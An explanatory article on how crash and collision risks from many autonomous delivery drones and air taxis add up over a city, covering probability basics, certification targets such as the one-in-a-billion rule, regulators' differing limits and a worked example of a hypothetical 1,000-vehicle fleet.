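# How per-vehicle failure probabilities add up when many autonomous flying vehicles share the same airspace

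## Autonomous flying vehicles in shared airspace and how they can fail

Autonomous flying vehicles are aircraft that software steers from take-off to landing, while people on the ground at most supervise. Delivery drones carry parcels and meals. Air taxis carry a few passengers across a city or to its airport. Most air taxi designs are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, so they can land on a rooftop or in the corner of a park. Both drones and air taxis fly low over people.

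NASA researchers call air traffic within a metropolitan area, with or without pilots aboard, urban air mobility. In *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Integration Concepts and Considerations*, Thipphavong, Apaza and colleagues expect it to grow from a few fixed routes between a few landing places, to a small network around one hub, and then to several hubs with perhaps orders of magnitude more vehicles in one area than today's air traffic system supports. Conventional aircraft spend most of their flight time over thinly populated land, by design, but city traffic is over dense neighborhoods nearly all the time. The NASA team therefore concludes that a mishap would almost certainly do substantial damage. That seems right for an aircraft with passengers but too strong for a parcel drone, which can crash in a garden without hurting anyone.

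A failure that is rare for one vehicle can be expected more often across a large group. A fault that occurs in a single vehicle once in a thousand years of continuous flight will occur about once a year when a thousand vehicles are always in the air.

### Services in late 2026

Drone delivery is a working business. Zipline, an American company known for flying blood to clinics in Rwanda, had made 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026). Its competitor Wing, a sister company of Google, reported well over one million in *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (sUAS News, 2026). In October, *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that more than 3 million Walmart customers could already order from Wing's drones and that the two companies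 were working toward 270 stores in nearly 20 US markets. A month later, Walmart agreed with Zipline on 300 more sites (Ohlemeier, 2026, *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, no longer treats drones as new. Its strategy to 2030, *Drone Normalization* (2026), lists seven certified drone carriers and a planned general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The rule would replace case-by-case waivers.

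Companies want to fly far more traffic than they do today. *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026) reported in late November that Zipline has asked for approval to make up to that many deliveries a day across the Phoenix and Tucson areas. At that maximum, Zipline would match its first 2.5 million deliveries in under three weeks. Uber and Zipline together aim for a million deliveries a day by 2029, according to *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet* (Daleo, 2026).

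The average number of drones in the air equals the number of flights per hour times the length of a flight in hours. If each Arizona delivery takes one 15-minute flight and the flights are spread evenly over 14 hours of the day (these are assumptions, not Zipline's figures), 130,000 deliveries a day would keep about 2,300 drones in the air over the two metropolitan areas at any moment during those hours.

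Air taxis are much further behind. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that nobody bought a ticket for an eVTOL air taxi in 2026 and that no eVTOL has an FAA type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* describes the regulations for powered-lift aircraft, the legal category for most of these designs, as fully updated, but each design must still be tested. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, November 2026) reports that the American developers Joby and Archer now aim to carry their first passengers in 2027. Joby has not yet begun the flight tests in which FAA pilots evaluate the aircraft for certification. Archer's permit covered only piloted flights from a runway, and its aircraft had not yet switched from vertical to winged flight with a pilot aboard.

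Three manufacturers are testing autonomous flight under the FAA's trial program for electric aircraft. According to AIN, only one of them, Elroy Air, is using an eVTOL, which carries cargo. Joby flew an automated Cessna Caravan, a conventional propeller airplane, from coast to coast while an operator on the ground monitored the flight. A safety pilot was on board and, by Joby's account, made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Reliable Robotics flew another Caravan in Albuquerque with a remote pilot in California and a safety pilot in the cockpit.

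China has gone further with pilotless passenger flight. The company EHang has completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). Its aircraft, the EH216-S, and the organization around it hold all four of the main Chinese certificates, for design, production, airworthiness and operation. But the Hefei service still had no permission to sell tickets to the public in summer 2026, according to *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper. EHang's chief executive attributed the delay to a serious accident in late June. It involved a piloted light sport plane with no direct connection to EHang, but regulators grew cautious about the whole industry. Production is also small. EHang delivered 35 EH216-series aircraft in the second quarter.

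### Failure rates, expected numbers and independence

A flight hour is one vehicle in the air for one hour, so 1,000 vehicles flying for an hour make 1,000 flight hours. A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per flight hour. The kind must be stated because a part can fail without causing a crash. EHang says its EH216-S, which has 16 rotors, can keep flying safely after some of them fail, so its rotor failure rate can be many times its crash rate.

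Multiplying the failure rate, λ, by the number of flight hours, T, gives the expected number of failures, λT. This is a long-run average, and it can be larger than one. The probability of at least one failure is a different quantity. If every flight hour carries the same small chance λ of a failure, independently of all the others, a single hour passes without one with probability 1 − λ, and all T hours do so with probability (1 − λ)^T, which is very close to e^(−λT). The probability of at least one failure is therefore about 1 − e^(−λT). For a failure rate of one per 100,000 flight hours the two quantities compare as follows:

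| Flight hours | Expected failures | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

When the expected number of failures is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one failure, so confusing the two does no harm. Above one expected failure, they diverge: a fleet that should expect 10 crashes a year and a fleet that should expect 100 are both practically certain to have at least one, so the probability no longer distinguishes them. The expected number is therefore more useful for large fleets.

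The formula for the probability also assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of another. If 1,000 vehicles each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a given day, and the crashes are independent, the expected number is one a day, the chance of at least one is 63%, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is around one in ten million. The crashes could instead all come from a fault in software that the vehicles share, which brings down all 1,000 together on one day in 1,000. Each vehicle's chance of crashing and the average number of crashes a day would be the same, but there would be no crashes on the other 999 days.

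Expected numbers of failures can be added whether or not the failures are independent, but the probability that several occur together is the product of their separate probabilities only if they are independent. Thipphavong and colleagues include eliminating "single points of failure and common failure triggers" among their principles for city air traffic. Engineers who follow this principle are in effect designing for the independence needed to multiply the probabilities.

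### Lone crashes and collisions

City air services have had fatal accidents that involved only one aircraft. Los Angeles Airways carried passengers and mail by helicopter from 1947. Thipphavong and colleagues recount that mechanical failures caused two accidents in 1968 that killed dozens of people, and that the company closed a few years later. Mechanical failures at New York Airways also killed passengers, crew and bystanders. In 1977, pieces of a broken rotor blade fell from the rooftop helipad of the Pan Am Building and killed a pedestrian on the street below. Single-vehicle crashes happen when a part breaks, a battery fails, software errs or a gust blows the vehicle into a building. These causes don't depend on how many other vehicles share the airspace, so at a constant failure rate, doubling the flight hours doubles the expected number of single-vehicle crashes.

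Collisions increase faster than the number of vehicles because each collision involves a pair. Ten vehicles form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. Most pairs are never near each other, so in practice the number of collisions depends on traffic density, the number of vehicles aloft at once per unit of airspace. When the density in a given airspace doubles, there are twice as many vehicles and each meets about twice as many others per hour, so the expected number of collisions rises about fourfold unless something keeps the vehicles apart.

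Making vehicles more reliable does less to prevent collisions than to prevent crashes involving a single vehicle. Two vehicles that are working perfectly will still collide if they reach the same point at the same moment and neither gives way. Some accidents begin with a fault that makes one vehicle drift off its route and into a nearby vehicle. These belong with collisions because they become more likely as the surrounding airspace fills.

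Three successive protections guard against collision. The first is strategic deconfliction, in which operators change their flight plans before take-off until the volumes of airspace they reserve do not overlap. This alone would be enough if every flight went as planned.

However, headwinds, late departures and faults take vehicles off their plans, and they must then be kept apart in flight. A traffic service on the ground, or software on board, tracks the vehicles' positions and projects them forward to find conflicts. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation if neither vehicle changes course. Loss of separation means that two vehicles are closer than the minimum distance set for them. An early conflict warning leaves time for a small correction, such as a slight change of speed, height or heading.

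Last-moment avoidance is used in the seconds when earlier measures have failed and vehicles are closing on each other. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot does much of this by eye. A vehicle without a pilot needs a detect-and-avoid system, the equipment and software that find other aircraft and steer the vehicle clear of them. The same system may also help maintain separation earlier in the encounter. The FAA wants all air traffic to move away from relying on pilots looking out of the window and toward locating other aircraft electronically.

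Two vehicles collide only if all three protections fail. Let p₁ be the probability that planning leaves a given pair on a collision course, p₂ the probability that separation in flight then fails, and p₃ the probability that last-moment avoidance then fails too. The pair collides with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If each is 1 in 100, the probability of a collision is one in a million.

p₂ and p₃ must describe how each protection performs when the earlier ones have already failed, and those cases are not typical. For example, if satellite positioning goes wrong and the vehicles report false locations, the error that defeats separation in flight may also defeat an avoidance system that relies on the same reports. In the worst case p₃ is close to 1, and the combined probability of failure rises from one in a million to about one in ten thousand.

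### The example city

An invented city, 20 km by 20 km, illustrates these quantities. For 14 hours every day, 1,000 pilotless air taxis are in the air over it at any time, all within a band of airspace 300 m deep. No city has anything like this traffic. The number of vehicles is more plausible than it may seem, since the Arizona proposal could put about 2,300 drones in the air, but each air taxi is heavy enough to kill people on the ground and may carry passengers.

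The example city's air taxis fly 1,000 × 14 = 14,000 hours a day, or 14,000 × 365 ≈ 5.1 million hours a year. For comparison, 吴 reported that EHang's EH216 series had made nearly 100,000 flights by August 2026. If each flight lasted ten minutes, which is a guess, they total about 17,000 hours, which the city's air taxis would fly in little more than a day.

The band of airspace has a volume of 20 × 20 × 0.3 = 120 cubic kilometers, so the average traffic density is about 8.3 air taxis per cubic kilometer. Seen from above, that is 2.5 per square kilometer. If they spread out evenly, each would have a square about 630 m on a side to itself, which an air taxi at 150 km/h crosses in 15 seconds. Real traffic would bunch along popular routes and around landing places, where the density could be many times the average.

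## Choosing an acceptable level of risk for the whole fleet

A regulator can limit the harm a fleet causes per flight hour or per city per year. Aviation mostly uses limits per flight hour. The target level of safety is the highest accident rate that a regulator or designer accepts.

The two kinds of cap diverge as traffic grows. A limit of r deaths per flight hour allows rT deaths a year for a fleet that flies T hours a year. European regulators currently accept one death on the ground per million drone flight hours. In the example city, where air taxis fly 5.1 million hours a year, that rate allows about 5 deaths a year. With ten times as many air taxis in the air, it allows 51, even though each one is as safe as before.

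If the limit is D deaths a year and the fleet flies T hours a year, the permitted rate is D/T deaths per flight hour, which falls as traffic grows. In the example city, a limit of one death a year permits 2 × 10^-7 deaths per flight hour. With ten times the traffic, the same limit permits 2 × 10^-8.

Hourly limits still have advantages. A manufacturer can design to one without knowing how many vehicles its competitors will sell, and a passenger's risk depends on hours spent flying. Under a yearly limit, someone has to divide the allowance among operators, and each new operator forces the others to become safer or fly less.

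### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known number in aircraft certification is 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large airplanes, traces it to the 1960s certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde. British regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of those accidents. Systems could therefore account for at most one severe accident per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.

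Checking a design against that total meant analyzing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found onerous. They took a shortcut. A failure condition is a state that one or more faults produce, such as the loss of all thrust, and it is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The regulators assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

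10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same values. These values are based on a rough reading of the 1960s accident record and a round-number guess at how many failure conditions there are. The FAA keeps them on the grounds that airliners designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An airliner with 100 catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, would suffer one of them every 10 million hours on average. If systems still caused only a tenth of severe accidents, the total rate would be one severe accident per million hours, a thousand times the limit for a single condition. The FAA warns that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations." In the example city, 100 conditions at the limit would produce a catastrophic failure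 about every two years.

Meeting the 10^-9 limit for catastrophic conditions is not enough for approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA also won't accept a calculated 10^-9 if experience shows that the condition does occur. It can, however, accept a result up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10^-9. Less severe conditions have looser limits. A hazardous condition, which may kill a small number of people other than the crew, can have a probability of up to about 10^-7 per hour.

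The assumption that systems cause 10% of accidents fits pilotless vehicles poorly. Pilots cause many of the other accidents, but they also rescue aircraft whose equipment has failed. The NASA memorandum *Understanding Risk in Urban Air Mobility* (Connors, 2020) cites observations that malfunctions occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights, and notes that regulators assume pilots will manage them. In Connors' example, an automatic throttle may fail once in 100,000 hours if a crew can take over. In an unmanned aircraft, the same device may fail only once in a billion hours, a requirement 10,000 times stricter.

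The number also doesn't cover every way software can fail. The FAA applies it only to "statistically controllable" hazards, such as parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. It assigns no probability to design errors in complex systems, relying instead on rigorous development methods. The calculation may therefore omit much of what could bring down a pilotless air taxi.

### Current limits for air taxis and drones

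The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the airliner figure to air taxis that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. Each catastrophic condition must have a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour or less, according to *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal by Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, that compares several authorities' limits. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives EASA's figure by dividing by 100, as for large aircraft. According to the conference paper *Special Condition Vtol* (2024), EASA set such a strict limit because of public expectations, wanting the highest level of safety for paying passengers and the people beneath them.

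The United States has been less strict. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) proposed to set safety objectives by an aircraft's weight, its number of seats and whether it carries passengers for hire. For small air taxis flying for hire, ANAC gives the draft limit as 10^-8, ten times EASA's. The FAA dropped the stricter treatment of flights for hire in its final policy, issued in 2026. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that four certification levels now depend only on seats and weight, and that this is closer to existing policy for airplanes and helicopters. For conventional aircraft of similar capacity, ANAC lists existing FAA limits of 10^-7 or 10^-8, depending on weight.

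ANAC itself proposes 10^-8 for air taxis with two to six passenger seats. It reached the figure by the Concorde method with different inputs:

| Aircraft | Assumed serious or fatal accidents per flight hour | Share caused by systems | Assumed catastrophic conditions | Limit for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest class of conventional airplane | 10^-4 | 10% | 10 | 10^-6 |
| Air taxi, two to six passengers (ANAC) | 10^-5 | 10% | 100 | 10^-8 |
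| Large airliner | 10^-6 | 10% | 100 | 10^-9 |

The inputs leave room for judgment. Brazilian and American records for comparable commercial flights, by airplane and helicopter, show 2 to 5 fatal accidents per million flight hours. ANAC expected small aircraft to do worse than the average and assumed 10 per million. The recorded rates would have given a limit of 2 to 5 × 10^-9, much closer to Europe's. But ANAC also thinks an air taxi probably has fewer than 100 catastrophic conditions, and using a smaller number would have loosened the limit. Choosing between 10^-8 and 10^-9 is therefore mostly a matter of deciding which existing aircraft's safety record air taxis should match.

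Limits for unmanned aircraft span a wider range. *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations for UAS Operations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) reproduces the table of limits from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones. The limits run from 10^-6 for each catastrophic condition in simple light drones to 10^-9 in large unmanned aircraft. For most of these drones, a condition that could kill even one person counts as catastrophic, whereas the death of one occupant of a conventional aircraft counts only as hazardous. The same probability can therefore represent different levels of protection for drones and conventional aircraft.

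Some manufacturers and operators object to the strict end of the range. When EASA consulted on its rules for high-risk drones in 2024, several of the 12 commenters called limits such as 10^-8 arbitrary and more cautious than those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that it had derived the drone limits from the total risk it accepts for drone flights.

Collisions have separate limits. For airliners en route, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, uses a target of 5 × 10^-9 fatal accidents per flight hour from loss of separation in each dimension (lengthwise, sideways and vertical). For drones, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives the European limits in the current edition of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). European operators use SORA to apply for permission to fly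 drones that are too risky for the lightly regulated open category but do not need full certification. SORA allows one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by looking out, and one per billion where air traffic controllers separate the traffic.

Both of SORA's collision limits concern drones hitting crewed aircraft. EASA has left collisions between two drones to future revisions of SORA, which also excludes carrying people. SORA therefore has no collision limit for the traffic in the example city, where pilotless air taxis mostly encounter each other.

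### Collective, individual and societal risk

Certification limits apply to individual vehicles, so to assess the risk a whole fleet poses to a city, Jiang and colleagues start from three measures that regulators already use around airports. All three concern third parties, people who have no responsibility for a flight and do not benefit from it.

Collective risk is the expected number of deaths among these people in an area in a year, found by adding up the expected deaths from each flight. Jiang and colleagues extend it to people aboard other aircraft. If a drone brings down an airliner, all the airliner's passengers are third parties to the drone flight.

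Individual risk is the yearly probability that the flights kill an unprotected person who stays permanently at one place on the ground. If flight i kills that person with probability p_i, and the flights are independent, the individual risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

which is very nearly the sum of the p_i when they are all small. Suppose each flight along a route has one chance in a trillion of killing a particular person below. A million flights a year, or about 2,740 a day, bring that person's risk to one in a million. The Netherlands sets its maximum at exactly this level, 10^-6 a year, for populated areas around hazardous installations, transport routes and airports.

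Societal risk describes how deaths cluster. It is usually a curve showing the probability, in a given year, of an accident that kills n or more third parties. Two cities might each expect an average of five deaths a year, the first from five accidents that each kill one person and the second from one accident every ten years that kills 50. The cities have the same collective risk but very different curves.

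Countries that limit societal risk require the frequency of accidents that kill at least n people to stay below C/n^α, where C sets the overall strictness and α sets how much stricter the limit is for larger accidents. With α = 1, as in Britain, the limit for accidents that kill at least ten people is one tenth of the limit for accidents that kill at least one. With α = 2, as in the Netherlands, it is one hundredth. Jiang and colleagues consider collective risk more useful as a common measure because countries disagree about α.

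If the example city has two million residents, or 5,000 per square kilometer, five deaths a year would give the average resident a yearly risk of 2.5 × 10^-6, two and a half times the Dutch limit. People who are always outdoors or who live under a busy route would face a higher risk. Collective risk alone would not show how risk differs between neighborhoods. Individual risk, in turn, does not account for how many people are exposed, so it is the same in a wasteland as in a crowded square if the same flights pass over both.

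### Adding up the flights of many operators

Jiang and colleagues compared these measures with five safety frameworks, two from Europe and JARUS and three from the FAA. None of the five added up the risk from many flights a year over the same area. The researchers gave the example of a company that keeps adding flights over a city. The frameworks might require it to assess each flight, but never to check whether the total risk remained acceptable.

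Some frameworks came closer than others to assessing risk for the whole fleet. The FAA's manual for controlled airspace covered every kind of third-party death that the researchers had listed, but it assessed risk per flight hour and one hazard at a time. An FAA order for uncontrolled airspace counted events per year, and its rarest class was for events expected less than once every ten years. But it applied that count to a single hazard in a single operation. If fifty operators each had one hazard that caused an accident every ten years, together they would have five such accidents a year.

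Jiang and colleagues classed the earlier edition of SORA they reviewed as qualitative, but EASA's September 2025 edition opens with numerical targets: fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, plus the collision limits. An operator first finds a ground risk class from 1 to 10, using the drone's size and speed and the population density below. Precautions such as softening the impact of a crash can lower the class. The operator then assesses the chance of meeting crewed aircraft. These two results determine which of six assurance levels applies. Higher levels require the drone to go out of control less often and the operator to provide more evidence.

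A drone must therefore be more reliable over a city center than over farmland to keep expected deaths per flight hour within the same target in both places. But none of SORA's ten steps adds up an operator's flights over a year or includes other operators' flights over the same streets, so SORA doesn't account for how many flights pass over each person. The main finding of Jiang and colleagues still applies to SORA.

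Averaging over a flight can hide further risk. The consultancy Egis reports in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that drone operators have tended to average the population density along a route. JARUS considers this approach better suited to crewed aviation, where the people most at risk are on board for the entire flight. A person on the ground is exposed only while the drone is close by. If a drone spends 54 minutes over empty fields and 6 minutes over a suburb, the average density is a tenth of the suburb's.

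An injury limit that looks small per flight hour can allow many injuries a year across a whole fleet. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* (Xue, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), a NASA study of collisions between drones, used two alternative targets for injuries on the ground, 1.5 × 10^-5 and 2 × 10^-7 per flight hour. With 10,000 operations an hour for 14 hours a day, the first allows 766 injuries a year and the second allows 10.

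The NASA totals are right only if each operation lasts an hour, because the targets are per flight hour and the 51.1 million figure (10,000 × 14 × 365) counts operations. If each operation lasted 15 minutes, the totals would be about 190 and 2.6. The example city has 1,000 vehicles aloft for the same 14 hours a day, so ten times its traffic matches the NASA scenario. The table applies the limits to the city for illustration, although regulators wrote none of them for a fleet of pilotless air taxis.

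| Limit | Per flight hour | Allowed per year, 1,000 vehicles aloft | Allowed per year, 10,000 vehicles aloft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries on the ground, looser target (Xue and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 77 | 766 |
| Injuries on the ground, stricter target (Xue and colleagues) | 2 × 10^-7 | 1 | 10 |
| Deaths on the ground, SORA (EASA) | 10^-6 | 5.1 | 51 |
| Collisions where pilots look out, SORA (EASA) | 10^-7 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
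| Collisions under air traffic control, SORA (EASA) | 10^-9 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

NASA's looser target would allow 15 injuries for every death that SORA allows. That ratio may be reasonable for light drones, which injure more people than they kill, but it would be optimistic for air taxis.

### Cars, airliners and people who gain nothing

How strict a limit should be depends largely on what the new traffic is compared with. An air taxi often replaces a car journey, so one option is to ask whether the flight is safer for the passenger and everyone else than the drive would have been. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is three to four deaths per 10 million hours of driving.

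An air taxi with one fatal accident per million flight hours would be about three times as dangerous as a car per hour. But at 150 km/h it covers 93 miles an hour, so it would have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the same as a car. Risk per mile is the fairer measure for somebody who needs to get across town, though the comparison still understates the air taxi's risk, because one crash can kill everyone aboard. It also assumes that the flight replaces a drive, so a trip that nobody would have made by car adds its whole risk to the city's total.

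Air taxis will sell seats to the public, and Connors assumes that they must meet the same requirements as airliners and other passenger aircraft. Passengers cannot inspect a vehicle or take over its controls, and they have little reason to expect less protection on a short flight than on a long one.

ANAC objects that helicopters and small airplanes already do the work air taxis are meant to do. Many single-engine helicopters fly over cities in Brazil and the United States, at a level of safety ANAC considers acceptable. Under airliner standards, an air taxi would have to meet stricter requirements than the helicopter it might replace. Much of the disagreement over air taxis comes from earlier differences over helicopters. European rules largely keep single-engine helicopters from carrying paying passengers over cities, so EASA's stricter limit for air taxis is consistent with what Europe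 already requires.

Comparing air taxis with helicopters is useful for judging the risk of one flight but less useful for judging the risk of a large fleet. People may tolerate the per-flight accident rate of a few dozen helicopters but object to the same rate from a thousand air taxis, because they would hear about accidents far more often.

Comparisons with airliners and helicopters don't establish how much protection the city owes people on the ground who never fly. Connors argues that these people should be given more weight, because safety rules have concentrated on those aboard. ANAC found that in 20 years of accidents to conventional aircraft, deaths on the ground were about 2% of the number on board. It accepts that air taxis are heavier than similar conventional aircraft, up to 50% larger, and less able to glide to an empty field. But it expects other safety requirements to compensate,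 and concludes that the extra danger on the ground doesn't justify a limit ten times stricter.

The 2% figure is weak support for that conclusion. It comes from flights over every kind of terrain, while air taxis would spend nearly all their time over dense neighborhoods. It also compares deaths on the ground with deaths on board, so it can't be applied to parcel drones, which carry no people. Roofs also protect people less well against heavier aircraft, and EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) record an increase in the take-off mass for its air taxi category from 3,175 to 5,700 kg.

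EASA chose SORA's targets so that drones would endanger third parties no more than crewed aviation does, a risk it regards as socially accepted. The weakness is again that the targets are set per flight hour. People have accepted the number of deaths that conventional aircraft cause on the ground, which depends on both the rate per hour and the modest number of hours flown over any one city. If drones matched that rate but flew many times more hours, they would cause more deaths than people have so far accepted.

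A strict limit on the risk to bystanders could ground drones that deliver blood as well as those that deliver takeaway meals. Cities also accept delivery trucks, even though they occasionally kill pedestrians who have no part in the delivery. Still, residents can't avoid drones flying over their homes, and the Dutch limit shows that a government can protect people from an imposed risk without banning its source.

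Passengers and residents should probably have separate risk limits. Passengers are exposed while they fly, so an hourly or per-mile limit suits them, and it can reasonably be compared with the risk of travelling by car, helicopter or airliner. Residents are exposed to every flight that passes, whoever operates it, so their limit should be yearly and cover the whole fleet.

Suppose the example city adopts the Dutch limit for individuals and allows one expected death a year among people on the ground. The average annual risk for each of its two million residents is then 5 × 10^-7, half the Dutch maximum, so a neighborhood with more than twice the average risk would need fewer flights or safer ones. Across the fleet, the city can accept 2 × 10^-7 deaths on the ground per flight hour, or half that rate if traffic doubles.

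## Adding up crashes that happen independently

The example city's limit is one expected death a year on the ground. Whether its air taxis stay within that limit depends on how many crash and how many people each crash kills. The crashes counted here each involve a single vehicle and are independent of each other.

### The chance of a crash and the expected number of crashes

The chance of at least one failure can be worked out from the number of vehicles as well as from flight hours. If each of N vehicles has probability p of crashing during a year, the probability of at least one crash is

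1 − (1 − p)^N

Keeping 1,000 air taxis over the city for 14 hours a day takes 5.11 million flight hours a year, the same as 1,000 vehicles flying 5,110 hours each. At a crash rate of 10^-6 per flight hour, each of those vehicles would have a 0.51% chance of crashing in a year, and the chance of at least one crash among them would be 99.4%.

Multiplying p by N gives the expected number of crashes, which is often mistaken for the probability of at least one crash. In this case the mistake would give a probability of 511%, which is obviously wrong. The error is harder to spot when the product is below one. At a crash rate of 10^-7, p times N is 0.51, but the chance of at least one crash is 40%. The product is higher because a year with two crashes counts twice toward the expected number but only once toward the probability.

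In practice nobody needs to know N. The expected number of crashes, λT, and the probability of at least one, about 1 − e^(−λT), depend only on the crash rate λ and the fleet's total flight hours T. Operators who own 2,000 air taxis and fly each of them half as much get the same result. With T at 5.11 million hours a year, the city can expect the following:

| Crash rate per flight hour | Expected crashes a year | Average time between crashes | Chance of at least one in a year | Same chance with ten times the traffic |
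|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 51 | 1 week | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10^-6 | 5.1 | 10 weeks | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 10^-7 | 0.51 | 2 years | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10^-9 | 0.0051 | 196 years | 0.5% | 5% |

The expected number of crashes is the right figure for estimating deaths or costs, or for checking a fleet against a yearly limit. The chance of at least one crash matters when a single crash would have drastic consequences, as it might for a company in its first year of service.

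The number of crashes varies from year to year, which neither figure shows. If crashes are independent and μ is the expected number, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. With 5.1 crashes expected, the city would have between two and eight in about nine years out of ten. Three crashes one year and eight the next would therefore be weak evidence that the air taxis had become less safe.

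### Finding the crash rate that a limit requires

A city can also choose a limit and calculate the highest crash rate that meets it. If it will accept M expected crashes a year, each vehicle's crash rate can be at most M/T. If it wants the chance of any crash to be at most P, the rate can be at most −ln(1 − P)/T.

In the example city, one expected crash a year requires a crash rate of 2 × 10^-7 per flight hour. A 90% chance of a year without a crash requires 2 × 10^-8, and a 95% chance of ten years without one requires 10^-9. The last rate equals the certification limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, but here it has to cover every cause of a crash.

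Meeting Uber and Zipline's target of a million drone deliveries a day would require similar reliability. If each delivery takes one 15-minute flight, the drones would fly 91 million hours a year. At 10^-6 crashes per flight hour, they would crash 91 times a year. Limiting that to one crash a year would require a rate of about 10^-8. A larger share of these crashes would be harmless than with air taxis, because parcel drones are much lighter.

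If vehicles can't reach the required rate, the only other option is to fly less. At 10^-6, the example city could keep only 196 air taxis aloft if it is to expect no more than one crash a year. American regulators have proposed similar limits for drones. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), permits for lower-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight, including parcel delivery, would restrict an operation's fleet size, the weight of its drones and the population density beneath them. The FAA sent its final rule for White House review in July 2026, but the text was not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Limiting the fleet reduces T, and limiting population density reduces the deaths per crash. But if the fleet limit applies to each permit separately, ten permit holders over the same suburb could still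 fly ten times the hours of one.

### From crashes to deaths on the ground

Many crashes kill nobody. In Daleo (2026), in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage*, the drone hit a power line, lost control and struck a garage door. The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is

crash rate × lethal area × population density × chance that shelter fails

The lethal area is the patch of ground on which the crash would kill an unprotected person. Researchers still use this formula with small variations. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last factor with a chance of death that depends on impact energy as well as shelter, and counts people in road vehicles separately from pedestrians.

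The example city has 5,000 residents per square kilometer. Suppose 80% of them, or 4,000 per square kilometer, have no shelter that would protect them from a falling air taxi. With a lethal area of 100 m², or 0.0001 km², each crash kills 0.4 people on average. At 10^-6 crashes per flight hour, the expected 5.1 crashes a year would kill about two people.

If crashes are equally likely everywhere in the city's 400 km², the individual risk is 5.1 × 0.0001 / 400, or about 1.3 × 10^-6 a year. The same fleet can therefore look acceptable, nearly acceptable or bad:

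| Measure | Fleet at 10^-6 crashes per hour | Limit | Fleet as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the ground per flight hour (SORA target) | 4 × 10^-7 | 10^-6 | 0.4 |
| Individual risk per year (Dutch limit) | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 1.3 |
| Expected deaths on the ground per year (example city's limit) | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

With ten times the traffic, the first multiple would stay at 0.4, while the others would rise to 13 and 20. To meet the city's own limit at today's traffic, the air taxis need a crash rate below about 5 × 10^-7. These measures all exclude the people on board. If each air taxi carried two passengers, the 5.1 crashes could kill ten more people a year.

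The lethal area and the shelter factor are both rough guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. Lum and Waggoner, in *A Risk Based Paradigm and Model for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, calculate the lethal area from the vehicle's width w and length L. A vehicle that falls straight down covers a circle:

π × (the larger of w and L, divided by 2, plus r)²

Here r is the radius of a person, 0.25 m. A vehicle that glides down at angle γ can hit anyone along the last stretch of its path, where it is lower than a person's height h, 1.75 m:

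(w + 2r) × (L + h/tan γ + 2r)

An air taxi 12 m wide and 7 m long would have a lethal area of about 120 m² if it fell vertically. If it glided 10 m forward for every meter of height lost, the area would be about 310 m², and deaths in the city would rise from two a year to six. EASA uses the descent of a fixed-wing drone as its standard model because the larger area gives a more cautious result.

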